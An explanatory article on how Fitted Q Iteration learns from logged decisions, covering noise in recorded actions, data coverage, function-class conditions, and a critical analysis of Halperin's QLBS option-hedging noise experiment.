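# How much noise in recorded actions off-policy value learning tolerates, and when large datasets recover the optimal policy

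## How Fitted Q Iteration learns from recorded decisions

Fitted Q Iteration (FQI) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns how to act from a record of past decisions. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions in sequence to collect as much reward as possible. Most reinforcement learning programs act, observe the result and adjust, but FQI uses only a fixed dataset that a person, a machine or another program has already produced. From this data, it estimates how much reward each action leads to and picks the action with the highest estimate. Researchers call this approach offline (or batch) reinforcement learning and use it where live experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. In these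 settings, the environment includes patients, users or students, who are hard to simulate accurately.

The people or programs whose decisions are recorded in such a dataset may have chosen badly, or partly at random. This is a problem for a learner that imitates them, but how well FQI learns depends much more on which choices are missing from the dataset than on how bad the recorded ones are.

### States, actions and the Q-function

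*Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005), the paper that gave FQI its name, tests the algorithm on a toy problem called "Car on the Hill", which illustrates the basic terms. A car in a valley should reach the top of a hill as quickly as possible without going too fast or backing out of the permitted area. The state is everything relevant when a decision is made, here the car's position and speed. The action is the choice made in that state, here full acceleration or full deceleration. The reward is a number that follows each action, here 1 for reaching the top at a permitted speed, −1 for leaving the permitted region in any other way, and 0 otherwise.

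A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the dataset. Each entry in the dataset is a transition, which consists of a state $s$, the action $a$ taken there, the reward $r$, and the next state $s'$. The horizon is the number of decisions in a task. If a task has no fixed end, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 weights a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so rewards much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead hardly matter.

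The Q-function of a policy gives, for each state and action, the expected total reward from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. The optimal policy has the highest Q-function of all, written $Q^*$, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right].$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the action's random outcomes. A policy that chooses the action with the largest $Q^*$ value in each state is optimal.

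The equation can also be used to find $Q^*$. Value iteration starts with any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, and takes the result as the next guess. Each such Bellman update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to $Q^*$. But value iteration requires knowing how the world responds to every action, and a dataset contains only examples of those responses.

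### The algorithm

FQI replaces the exact update with regression, the ordinary statistical task of predicting a number from inputs.

1. Set the estimate $\hat Q_0$ to zero everywhere.
2. For every transition in the dataset, compute a target: $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q_{k-1}(s',a')$.
3. Fit a regression that predicts these targets from the recorded pairs $(s,a)$. The fitted function is $\hat Q_k$.
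4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then choose in each state the action with the largest estimate.

In the first round, the targets are just the immediate rewards. The second round adds the best reward available one step later, and each later round adds another step. On the hill, value therefore spreads backwards from the top. Ernst and colleagues found that the changes between successive estimates shrank at first, grew from round 5 to a peak at round 19, and then shrank for good. Most of their recorded states lay near the valley floor, several steps from any reward, so it took that many rounds for rewards to affect the estimates there.

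Fitted Q Iteration does not require a particular regression method. Ernst and colleagues used decision trees and averages of many trees, while others use neural networks. Ernst and colleagues also assumed nothing about how the transitions were produced, so the algorithm can use one long run or thousands of unconnected fragments, though the quality of its answer will vary.

Deep Q-learning, which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applied to video games, is closely related to FQI. A neural network estimates the Q-function from screen images and is trained on random samples of the program's stored experience. In the standard version, a second copy of the network, called the target network, is used to compute the $\max$ term. It stays fixed for a number of training steps and is then updated to match the first. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues,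 2019) showed that with independent samples and large batches, the method reduces to FQI with a neural network, where each period between target updates corresponds to one round of FQI. The main difference is that deep Q-learning normally keeps acting and adding to its data, while FQI learns from a fixed dataset.

### Why a noisy choice is not a noisy label

In ordinary supervised learning, errors in the training labels are errors in the thing to be learned. It is tempting to see a dataset full of bad actions in the same way. But in FQI the action is an input to the regression. The label is the target in step 2, and for any fixed function $Q$ its expected value is

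$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right],$$

which is exactly the Bellman update of $Q$ at $(s,a)$. Antos, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs*, use this identity to explain why FQI imitates value iteration. The behaviour policy does not appear in it. Once the car has braked at a given position and speed, what happens next is the same whether an expert, a beginner or a coin chose the brake. (The state has to include whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome. Otherwise the reason for the action does matter.)

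The $\max$ is essential. Suppose the first choice is between "left", which gives a reward of 3 and ends the task, and "right", which gives no reward and leads to two buttons with rewards of 10 and 0. The behaviour policy pressed the 0 button nine times in ten, so recorded totals after "right" average 1, and comparing averages favours "left". FQI learns the buttons' values in its first round and assigns the larger one to "right" in its second. Without discounting, "right" then has a value of 10 and "left" a value of 3, so FQI chooses "right".

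An average of 1 is the correct value of the action "right" if the same clumsy button-presser continues afterwards. On-policy methods estimate the value of the policy that generated the data, while off-policy methods estimate the value of some other policy. FQI is off-policy because its target uses the value of the best next action, regardless of which action was recorded next.

Importance sampling, an older off-policy method, keeps whole recorded sequences and gives more weight to those that the policy of interest would have been likely to produce. It scales badly with sequence length, a problem Jiang and Xie call the curse of horizon. If a coin flip chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps, any particular sequence of actions occurs about once in a million runs. FQI splits the sequences into individual steps, so it needs examples of each relevant action in each relevant state, but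 not of each complete sequence.

After the first round, $\hat Q_k$ comes from the same data that the next regression uses. Antos and colleagues point out that the regression may then fail, however large the dataset, if the functions $\hat Q_k$ can be arbitrarily complicated, and they limit the set of functions to rule this out.

### A thousand samples and two actions

What the behaviour policy does control is how many samples each action gets. The effect is easiest to see with a single state, two actions and no future. FQI then amounts to averaging the rewards of each action and choosing the higher average. Let individual rewards scatter around their mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ samples of the two actions, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

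$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}.$$

The table gives the result for 1,000 samples. The third column assumes normally distributed rewards and a true difference of $0.2\sigma$ between the actions. The last column gives the number of samples an uneven log needs to match the precision of the even one.

| Split of the log | Standard error of the difference | Chance of picking the worse action | Samples needed to match the even split |
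|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 0.063σ | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 900 / 100 | 0.105σ | 3% | about 2,800 |
| 990 / 10 | 0.318σ | 26% | about 25,000 |

In these figures, precision does not depend on whether the common action is the good one or the bad one, so a behaviour policy that chooses wrongly 90% of the time yields the same precision as one that chooses rightly 90% of the time. The most informative log here comes from a policy that chooses between the two actions at random with equal probability. An uneven log can match its precision with more data, roughly 25 times as much for a 99-to-1 split, as long as the rare action appears at all. If it never appears, no number of samples helps. Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Batch reinforcement learning and fitted Q iteration*, uses that case to show why every guarantee in this field needs some assumption about the data.

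Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the recorded action from the state and ignores rewards, so more data only makes it copy the log more accurately. If the better action makes up 10% of the log, a clone that reproduces the recorded frequencies gets the same reward as the behaviour policy, and a clone that always takes the most common action does worse. FQI picks the better action from the same 1,000 samples about 97% of the time. If the better action instead makes up 99% of the log, cloning the most common action is right every time, while FQI still errs in about a quarter of such datasets because a very good behaviour policy provides so little evidence about the alternatives.

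### Three kinds of noise

The word "noise" covers at least three things in this subject, with different effects on FQI.

Action noise is randomness or error in which action is taken, when the log correctly records that action. For example, a driver means to accelerate but hits the brake by mistake, the car brakes, and the log contains "brake". This is the kind of noise in the table that looks harmless, because it shifts samples from one action to another but leaves each sample valid.

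Record error is a mismatch between the action taken and the action logged. For example, if a car brakes but the log says "accelerate", Fitted Q Iteration counts the consequences of braking towards the value of accelerating. A larger dataset only makes the algorithm estimate the wrong average more precisely.

When rewards and transitions are random, the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. This randomness is the $\sigma$ of the example, and averaging removes it. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, puts the uncertainty about a state-action pair at roughly one over the square root of the number of times the pair occurs in the data. However, the regression must average the targets for the noise to be removed. On a problem with strongly random movements, Ernst and colleagues grew trees until each matched its training targets perfectly. The resulting Q-function was jagged and chaotic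 because the trees had also fitted the noise.

Whether noise belongs to the transitions or counts as a record error depends on what the log contains. In the same problem, "Left or Right", a point moves along a line, and a random disturbance is added to every commanded move. The log records the command. The learned policy will also issue commands and be subject to the same disturbance, so the noise belongs to the transitions and does no lasting harm. If the disturbance had existed only during data collection, the same log would have contained record errors.

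### What the data must contain

Coverage is the degree to which the data contain the states and actions that a policy would visit. It is usually measured by the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. If a policy spends half its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio for that pair is 50, and if the pair is absent from the data, the coefficient is infinite.

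With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, a log almost never contains the exact action of interest, so the learner has to rely on nearby actions. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) constructs a set of problems that can be told apart only by records close to one particular state and action. The rest of the dataset, however large, doesn't help the learner find the right action in that state.

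Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the data and those that the learned policy encounters. In the hill problem, a car driven by coin flips spends most of its time around the valley floor, whereas a competent driver soon reaches slopes and speeds that random driving seldom reached. Ernst and colleagues found some of their largest errors in Q in such sparsely visited regions.

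An extrapolation error is a wrong value estimate for an action that is rare or absent in the data. The $\max$ in the target selects whichever estimate is too high, so these errors do not cancel out. In the one-state example, if both actions have the same true value, the larger of the two averages exceeds it by an expected $0.025\sigma$ with an even split and $0.127\sigma$ with a 99-to-1 split. In a longer task, that excess enters the targets for earlier states, and the next round adds to it.

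The standard defence is pessimism, which lowers value estimates where the data are thin. If the learner subtracts two standard errors from each average in the 99-to-1 log, the rare action has to look better by $0.57\sigma$ to be chosen. This prevents most false winners, but a rare action with a real advantage of $0.2\sigma$ is then chosen only about one time in eight. Jiang and Xie show that, in theory, a pessimistic learner needs data that cover only the one good policy it hopes to match. Plain FQI also needs coverage of whatever policy it ends up with, which nobody knows in advance, so the standard analysis assumes coverage of every policy. In a task that branches in two at each of 20 steps and never rejoins, no dataset can achieve a coverage coefficient below about a million for all policies at once.

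### What the regression must be able to express

*Offline Minimax Soft-Q-learning Under Realizability and Partial Coverage* (2023) lists the classical requirements of FQI as full coverage and two conditions on the function class, the set of functions that the regression can return. When all three hold, the error approaches zero as the dataset and the number of rounds grow.

Realizability is the assumption that the regression's function class contains the true Q-function. It fails, for example, when a drug's benefit rises with the dose and then falls, but the regression can fit only straight lines. The method then can't find the best dose, which lies in the middle, however much data it has.

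Bellman completeness is the assumption that one exact Bellman update never leads out of the class. It sounds like a technicality, but without it FQI can fail on a problem with no noise at all. Take two states and a single action, so that there are only values to estimate. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both true values are 0. Let the class consist of all pairs $(w, 2w)$. It is realizable, since $w=0$ is the truth. With $\gamma = 0.95$, though, the Bellman update of $(w, 2w)$ is $(1.9w, 1.9w)$, and the class contains no pair of equal numbers except zeros. The regression has to settle for the nearest member. If half the records come from each state, least squares multiplies $w$ by 1.14 in every round. Starting from $w=1$, fifty rounds bring it to about 700. (A start at exactly zero would stay there, but any small error sets the growth going.)

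John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published the divergence result behind this example in 1996. Jiang and Xie use it to make the same point, that Fitted Q Iteration can diverge even with unlimited data, exact fitting and a class that contains the right answer. Enlarging the class may not help, because a larger class can lose completeness. The class containing only the pair $(0,0)$ is complete. Adding the other pairs $(w,2w)$ makes it incomplete, and allowing every pair of numbers makes it complete again.

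The example also shows an exception to the claim that the behaviour policy affects only sample counts. If one record in ten comes from state 1, instead of one in two, the multiplier drops to 0.976 and the estimate converges to the correct value of zero. When the function class cannot represent the target, the mix of records in the log determines where the regression fits well, and adding more data with the same mix does not fix the poor fit elsewhere. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) attributes this kind of instability to a mismatch between the states in the data and those the evaluated policy would visit. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) reweights the data to reduce the mismatch and obtains convergence without completeness for a smoothed version of FQI.

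### What it means to recover the optimal policy

In the strictest sense, recovering the optimal policy means that the estimated Q-function equals $Q^*$ everywhere. A weaker standard is choosing the right action in each state, which requires the estimates to rank actions correctly but allows them all to be off by the same amount. The weakest standard is small suboptimality, defined as the optimal policy's expected return minus the learned policy's. A policy can meet this standard despite choosing wrongly in many states, if the mistakes reduce the return only slightly or the states rarely occur.

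In experiments by Ernst and colleagues on "Left or Right", differences in value accuracy hardly mattered for choosing actions. They ran several tree methods on 2,010 transitions with random actions and measured how far each estimate was from satisfying the Bellman equation. The mean squared discrepancy ranged from 0.60 to 1.96, yet the returns of the resulting policies were all within about one percent of each other.

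In the hill problem, the data came from 1,000 episodes of actions chosen by coin flip. Only 18 of the 58,090 transitions included the reward for reaching the top. The policy FQI learned still followed an optimal route from the valley floor, where every episode had started and the data had the best coverage. But its average score over a grid of starting positions and speeds was about 0.295, compared with 0.360 for the optimal policy.

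With an ensemble of randomised trees, more data raised the score from 0.12 after 100 episodes to 0.25 after 300 and 0.29 after 1,000. The regression method mattered about as much, as scores for the tree-based methods ranged from 0.17 to 0.30 on the full 1,000 episodes. Only two transitions in the smallest dataset included the reward for reaching the top. Tree bagging trains each tree on a random resample that omits about a third of the records, so its trees often missed these transitions, and it scored −0.09 there.

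## Option hedging with randomised hedges

In the car-on-the-hill data, each action was chosen by coin flip from two options. Many real decisions are amounts, such as how many shares to hold, and many real logs come from people who act approximately right. Halperin (2018), in *The QLBS Q-Learner Goes NuQLear*, simulated such a log for an option seller whose optimal actions are known. Halperin multiplied each optimal action by a random factor and found that this barely changed the option price FQI produced. The paper infers that completely random actions would do as well if the dataset were large enough.

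However, the option price is a poor test of whether FQI has learned how to hedge, and the inference depends on features of option hedging that few other problems share.

### The option seller's problem

A European put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a fixed date. If the strike is 100 and the stock ends at 90, the seller pays 10. If the stock ends above 100, the seller pays nothing. To prepare for the payout, the seller puts the money received for the option into a hedge portfolio of stock and cash. The seller loses money on the put when the stock falls, so the right hedge is a negative holding of stock. To create it, the seller borrows shares and sells them, which earns money when the price drops.

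Suppose an option has one period left, the stock is at 100 and will move to either 103 or 97, and interest is zero. The option pays 3 if the stock falls and nothing otherwise. A seller who is short half a share loses 1.5 on the shares if the stock rises and gains 1.5 if it falls, and so needs 1.5 in cash either way. A seller who is short only a quarter of a share needs 0.75 if the stock rises and 2.25 if it falls. If the stock can also stay at 100, no hedge removes all the uncertainty, because only the half-share hedge requires the same cash after a rise as after a fall, and with that hedge the seller needs nothing if the stock doesn't move.

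The Black-Scholes model, the standard theory of option prices since 1973, assumes that the seller can adjust the hedge continuously and at no cost. Under its assumptions about stock prices, the hedge then matches the payout exactly, so no risk remains and the option has a single correct price. Real sellers adjust their hedges at intervals, which leaves some risk between adjustments. *QLBS* (Halperin, 2017), named after Q-learning and Black-Scholes, treats hedging at intervals as a reinforcement learning task.

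In QLBS, the state is the stock price with its average trend removed, and the action $a_t$ is the number of shares held from date $t$ to the next. Let $\Pi_t$ be the money that the seller needs at date $t$ to end up with exactly the payout. At expiry it equals the payout, and for earlier dates

$$\Pi_t = \gamma\,(\Pi_{t+1} - a_t\,\Delta S_t),$$

where $\Delta S_t$ is the stock's price change over the period beyond what interest would add, and $\gamma$ discounts for interest. Different future stock prices lead to different values of $\Pi_t$, so the seller doesn't know it at date $t$. A good hedge makes it less uncertain.

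### Why the Q-function is a parabola

The reward at each date is the trading gain from the hedge minus a penalty for the remaining uncertainty:

$$R_t = \gamma\, a_t\, \Delta S_t - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_t[\Pi_t].$$

The risk aversion $\lambda$ sets the price of a unit of variance, and the subscript on the variance means that it uses only what the seller knows at date $t$. Inserting the formula for $\Pi_t$ gives

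$$\mathrm{Var}_t[\Pi_t] = \gamma^2\left(\mathrm{Var}_t[\Pi_{t+1}] - 2a_t\,\mathrm{Cov}_t[\Pi_{t+1},\Delta S_t] + a_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t[\Delta S_t]\right).$$

The hedge appears here only as $a_t$ and $a_t^2$, so the expected reward is a downward-opening parabola in the hedge. In the one-period example with two outcomes, the variance is $9(a+0.5)^2$, which is smallest at $a=-0.5$, a short position of half a share.

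The Q-function also contains the value of the next state, which could depend on the hedge in some more complicated way. Halperin excludes this with another standard assumption, that the seller's own trades do not move the stock price. The next stock price then has the same distribution whatever the hedge, and the expected value of the next state is a constant as far as $a_t$ is concerned. For each date and stock price, $Q^*$ is therefore exactly a parabola in the hedge, with its peak at

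$$a_t^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t[\Pi_{t+1},\Delta S_t]}{\mathrm{Var}_t[\Delta S_t]} + \frac{\mathbb{E}_t[\Delta S_t]}{2\gamma\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_t[\Delta S_t]}.$$

The first term minimises risk. The second adds stock as an investment if the stock tends to grow faster than the interest rate. Halperin's experiments drop the second term to make the results comparable with Black-Scholes. The option price is the negative of the optimal Q-value at the first date, so the optimal Q-function gives both the price and the hedge.

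Assuming that trades don't affect the stock price makes this problem much easier than driving. A hedge changes only the seller's money, whereas braking changes where the car goes next. The distribution of stock prices is therefore the same under every hedging policy, so distribution shift can affect the actions but not the states.

### Working backwards from expiry

An option expires on a fixed date, so FQI needs only one regression per date, working backwards from the last. Each regression's inputs are the stock price and the logged hedge, and its targets use the estimate for the following date.

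Halperin describes the dependence on the stock price with 12 splines, smooth bumps that each cover part of the price range. Each spline has three coefficients, for a constant, $a$ and $a^2/2$. Ordinary linear least squares finds the resulting 36 coefficients for each date in one step. Adding 0.001 to the diagonal of the least-squares matrix keeps it invertible.

Every function in this class is a parabola in the hedge, and so is the true Q-function. An exact Bellman update also produces a parabola in the hedge, whatever function it starts from. Realizability and Bellman completeness therefore hold by construction with respect to the action, and only the dependence on the stock price is approximate.

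### The noise test

The simulated stock starts at 100, rises by 5% a year on average and has a volatility of 15%. The interest rate is 3%. The option is a one-year put with a strike of 100, and the seller adjusts the hedge 24 times a year. Halperin simulated 50,000 stock paths, or 1.2 million transitions, and set $\lambda$ to 0.001.

Halperin first solved the problem with full knowledge of the model, which gave a benchmark price of 4.90 ± 0.12, where the error is one standard deviation over two runs with fresh stock paths. The Black-Scholes price, which includes no charge for risk, is 4.53. Halperin then ran FQI on a log of optimal hedges and their rewards, and it gave the same price as the benchmark, 4.90 ± 0.12.

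To create the noisy logs, Halperin multiplied each optimal hedge by a separate uniform random draw from $[1-\eta,\,1+\eta]$, with $\eta$ set to 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.5. At the highest level, a correct hedge of −0.39 shares, the Black-Scholes hedge at the first date, can become anything from about −0.20 to about −0.59. The log contains the hedges the seller actually held, so this is action noise, not recording error. Each of the two runs used five random scenarios per noise level.

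Halperin calls the effect on the price "rather mild", at least for moderate noise. The average price does not move steadily in one direction as the noise grows, and Halperin attributes this to the small number of scenarios. Even without action noise, the prices from two runs with a standard deviation of 0.12 differ by about 0.2, more than half the gap between the QLBS and Black-Scholes prices. An effect of action noise would have to be fairly large to stand out from this variation.

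### A price that hardly depends on the hedge

Halperin measured the option price, not the quality of the learned hedges. The price depends only weakly on the hedges here because $\lambda$ is so small that the parabola is nearly flat. Its curvature is $q = 2\lambda\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t[\Delta S_t]$, or about 0.019 at the first date, when the stock typically moves by 3.1 before the next adjustment. A hedging error of a whole share changes the price by $q/2$, which is less than 0.01 on an option worth almost 5.

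A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the price is a weak test of whether the seller has learned from the log. If the seller learns nothing and keeps using the noisiest hedges in the experiment ($\eta = 0.5$), the noise leaves the average trading gain unchanged but adds variance to $\Pi_t$. The first hedge adds about 0.12, and later ones add more because hedges close to expiry are often near a full share. The price formula adds 0.001 per unit of variance at every date up to the one where the noise enters, which raises the price by about 0.06 over the year. This is less than the 0.12 difference in price between runs without noise.

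The noise-free log contains exactly one hedge for each date and stock price, so it has no information about how any other hedge would have performed. FQI still got the right price from it, because the price depends only on the value of the optimal hedge.

*Discrete Hedging and Pricing of European Options using Reinforcement Learning* (Sami, 2020), a master's thesis based on QLBS, tests hedges directly by measuring the mean squared difference between the learned hedge and the Black-Scholes hedge for different estimators and sample sizes. In market data, a good price also seems to be weak evidence of a good hedge. *Reinforcement Learning for Option Hedging* (2026) extends QLBS with trading costs and tests it on options on two exchange-traded funds, SPY and XOP, where the models that matched option prices better did not necessarily hedge better.

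### Where the next hedge comes from

In ordinary FQI, the target contains the maximum of the fitted Q-function at the next state. Halperin's target instead evaluates the fitted function at the hedge given by the analytical formula. The paper calls it "completely wrong" to use the peak of the fitted parabola, because that would bring back the upward bias that the $\max$ caused in the one-state example.

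The formula also gives the learner most of what a test should require it to learn. To apply it, Halperin needs the stock paths, the payout and the form of the reward, but no evidence from the log about which hedges earned more. The learner therefore has the right next hedge at every date, however noisy the log is. The regression only has to estimate the value of a policy that is already known. That is a legitimate off-policy task, but it's easier than finding the policy, and the extrapolation errors that make FQI fragile cannot affect the choice of action.

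The hedge formula is also not quite consistent with the rewards. Halperin drops the investment term from the hedges but says that the rewards for the noisy hedges follow the full formula, which includes the trading gain. With the paper's settings, the investment term is about 4.4 shares at the first date, so the Q-function for these rewards peaks at a purchase of about 4 shares per option. Every hedge in the log at that date is a sale of 0.2 to 0.6 shares. A learner that maximised this Q-function would therefore have to extrapolate far beyond the log, and with unlimited data it would learn to speculate on the stock. The experiment's "optimal" hedges instead minimise risk, which is a sensible goal but differs from maximising the logged rewards.

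### Noise centred on the right answer

The random factor in Halperin's test has an average of 1, so the logged hedges for a given date and stock price average out to the optimal hedge. A learner could therefore find the optimal hedge without using the rewards, by regressing the logged hedges on the stock price (behaviour cloning). At the first date, all 50,000 paths start from the same price, so the regression is a simple average. Even with $\eta = 0.5$, its standard error is only 0.0005 shares. Results from robot demonstrations with zero-mean noise also call for caution, because averaging can remove the noise without using rewards.

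If every seller in the log hedged about 30% too little, with some random variation, averaging the recorded hedges would reproduce the mistake, while FQI could in principle use the rewards to correct it. Halperin's noise has no such systematic error, so the experiment can't show whether FQI does better than imitation.

Because the trades in a hedging log do not move the stock, the stock paths are enough to work out what a different hedge would have earned. A driving log, by contrast, does not show what would have happened if the car had accelerated instead of braking. Halperin uses this property of hedging logs in another part of the paper, where the log contains hedges but no rewards. If $\lambda$ is known, the formula supplies the missing rewards, and the solution is the same as before.

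### A one-period version

A smaller problem shows what the noise level does to the price and to the hedge separately. The following calculation is not in Halperin's papers. There is one period and one state, and the reward is

$$R = v - \frac{q}{2}(a-a^*)^2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $v$ is the value of the best hedge $a^*$, $q$ is the curvature, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The log contains $n$ hedges, each equal to $a^*$ times a uniform draw from $[1-\eta,\,1+\eta]$. The learner knows that the curve is a parabola, fits one by least squares and chooses its peak.

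The true curve has zero slope at $a^*$, but noise tilts the fitted one. As in any regression, the slope is easier to estimate if the inputs are more spread out. The variance of the logged hedges is $a^{*2}\eta^2/3$, so the fitted slope at $a^*$ has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{3}{a^{*2}\eta^2}.$$

If $n$ is large enough to pin down the curvature, a slope error of $e$ moves the peak by $e/q$. Missing the best hedge by $e/q$ costs $\frac{q}{2}(e/q)^2 = e^2/(2q)$. The expected loss from using the estimated best hedge is therefore about

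$$\frac{3\sigma^2}{2\,q\,a^{*2}\,\eta^2\,n}.$$

More action noise makes the loss smaller. Raising $\eta$ from 0.15 to 0.5 divides the loss by $(0.5/0.15)^2$, or about 11, so the noisier log needs only about one eleventh of the data for the same loss. This agrees with the two-action example, where the log with the most even mix of actions was the most informative.

The estimated value behaves differently. If the learner already knows $a^*$ and only reads off the height of the fitted parabola there, the variance of that estimate is

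$$2.25\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

whatever $\eta$ is. A plain average of $n$ rewards at $a^*$ would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and the factor of 2.25 is the cost of estimating the curvature as well. A larger $\eta$ stretches the cloud of data sideways, but this has no effect on how precisely the data determine the height in the middle.

Halperin's test is of this second kind because the formula supplies the hedge and the regression estimates its value. The calculation predicts that noise has a mild effect on the price, and the effect would look the same with far too little data to find the hedge.

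In fact, they probably were too few. At the first date, the target varies from path to path by about 0.4. Most of that comes from the hedge noise, 0.11 shares times a stock move of 3.1, and the rest comes from the part of the option's price change that no fixed hedge can offset. In the one-period model, the standard error of the fitted curvature is $6.7\,\sigma/(a^{*2}\eta^2\sqrt{n})$. With 50,000 paths and $\eta = 0.5$, it is about 0.32, while the true curvature is 0.019. The fitted parabola would open upwards in almost half of all such datasets and would then have no best hedge at all. Reducing the standard error to a third of the curvature would take more than 100 million paths. (The calculation treats the noise as equally large for all hedges, which is only roughly true in QLBS.)

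Halperin writes, about portfolios of several options, that less data is needed when the data are more consistent. This holds for a learner that averages the logged hedges. In the one-period result, a learner that compares rewards needs more data when the hedges are more consistent, because perfectly consistent hedges give it no different hedges in the same situation to compare.

### When the curve is not a parabola

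All of this depends on the reward being a quadratic function of the hedge. When we fit a parabola, we use rewards from hedges far from $a^*$ to estimate the reward near $a^*$, which is valid only if the same parabola describes both regions.

Suppose the true reward also contains a term $c\,(a-a^*)^3$, so that hedging too much and hedging too little have different costs. Least squares then tilts the parabola by $0.6\,c\,a^{*2}\eta^2$ even with unlimited data. The learner misses the best hedge and loses

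$$\frac{0.18\,c^2 a^{*4}\eta^4}{q}$$

on average, on top of the loss from random noise. No amount of data removes this loss, and it rises with the fourth power of the noise level. The table compares the three effects for Halperin's noise levels.

| Noise level η | Data needed to find the best hedge (η = 0.5 counts as 1) | Variance of the value at a known best hedge | Permanent loss from a cubic term (η = 0.15 counts as 1) |
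|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 11.1 | 2.25σ²/n | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 2.25σ²/n | 7.7 |
| 0.35 | 2.0 | 2.25σ²/n | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.25σ²/n | 123 |

Wide noise helps if the function class is right, and it may help even with the wrong class if the dataset is small. With the wrong class and a large dataset, the permanent loss dominates, and a log that stays close to good hedges gives a better result. A more flexible regression could follow the true curve, but distant records would not help it. The price estimate can also be wrong, because a term in $(a-a^*)^4$ does not cancel out at the centre of the log as a cubic term does.

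In realistic markets, the curve is no longer a parabola, for at least two reasons. First, a large trader's purchases push the price up, so the value of the next state depends on the hedge. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning on Path-dependent Options* (2025) cites a version of QLBS by Özsoy and Uğur for this case. Second, trading costs money, and *Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging* (2026) includes a cost proportional to the value of the shares traded. This cost puts a kink in the curve at the seller's current holding, because moving away from it in either direction costs money. It also makes the current holding part of the state, so today's hedge influences tomorrow's state, as braking does for the car.

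### Completely random hedges

Halperin's strongest claim is that actions in the training data "can be completely random" as long as there is enough market data. He argued this in the 2017 paper and repeated it in the 2018 paper as an implication of the noise test. *Fitted Q-iteration*, an assignment in his Coursera course *Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, also states that the learner will find an optimal policy as the number of paths goes to infinity. But the noisiest hedges in the test are still within 50% of the optimum and always have the right sign. The test did not come close to random hedging, so the claim has to rest on theory.

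Much of the theory favours learning from random hedges in this problem. Stock prices are the same under random hedges as under good ones, so the data cover the states equally well. In most tasks with many steps, by contrast, random actions rarely reach the states that matter, and the data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. Random hedges also cover a wider range of actions. If the seller picks hedges uniformly between −1 and 0 at the first date, the one-period model needs about a quarter of the data it needs with $\eta = 0.5$, provided the reward noise stays the same. In QLBS the noise increases, because a badly wrong hedge exposes the seller to the stock's movements, and this cancels the gain.

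A more serious problem is that the reward contains the variance of $\Pi_t$, which depends on the hedges at all later dates. If the logged rewards use the portfolio that the seller actually held, each one includes a penalty for noise in later hedges. FQI can correct for the current hedge, because that is an input to the regression, but it cannot remove the effect of the later ones. The identity from the first section then fails, because the behaviour policy no longer drops out of the expected target.

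By the same rough calculation as above, this would raise the price by only about 0.06 for Halperin's noisiest logs. With hedges drawn uniformly between −1 and 0 throughout the year, the increase would be around 0.6, which is larger than the difference between the QLBS and Black-Scholes prices. More paths would only make the estimate of the inflated price more precise. Recomputing the rewards as if all later hedges had been optimal would correct the price. This is possible here because the stock paths do not depend on the hedges, but it again relies on knowledge that most logs do not provide.

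Halperin noted in 2017 that the model's portfolio value at any date depends on the future. The two QLBS papers of 2026, *Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging* and *Reinforcement Learning for Option Hedging*, address this for reasons unrelated to noisy logs. Both redefine the value function to use only information available at each date. They also describe an alternative that tracks the portfolio forwards and bases the reward on how far it misses the payout at expiry.

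Other follow-up work has varied the market rather than the recorded hedges. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Option Pricing and Hedging* (2023), for example, examines different volatilities, hedging frequencies and distances between the strike and the stock price. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the noise test with completely random hedges, although it would take only a small change to the simulation.

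## Random actions in small, finite decision problems

Random hedges would not change the stock prices in an option seller's log, but in many other tasks a single random action can end an episode before it reaches useful states. This effect is easiest to study in problems small enough for a table with one entry per state and action. Such a table can store any Q-function, so realizability and Bellman completeness hold automatically, and the results depend only on the data.

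### What a table guarantees

When FQI stores its values in a table, its regression step sets the new estimate for each state-action pair to the mean of the targets recorded for that pair. This is equivalent to estimating every transition probability by its frequency in the log and running value iteration on the estimated model, which theorists call the plug-in method.

If the behaviour policy gives every action positive probability in every state, every state-action pair that any policy can reach keeps appearing as the log grows. The averages therefore converge to the true expectations, and the estimates converge to $Q^*$. The typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes.

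The learned policy usually becomes optimal much sooner than the value estimates become exact. A finite problem has a smallest gap in value, across all states, between the best action and the next best. Once every estimate is off by less than half that gap, FQI ranks the best action first in every state. The chance that it ranks a worse action first in any state falls exponentially with more data.

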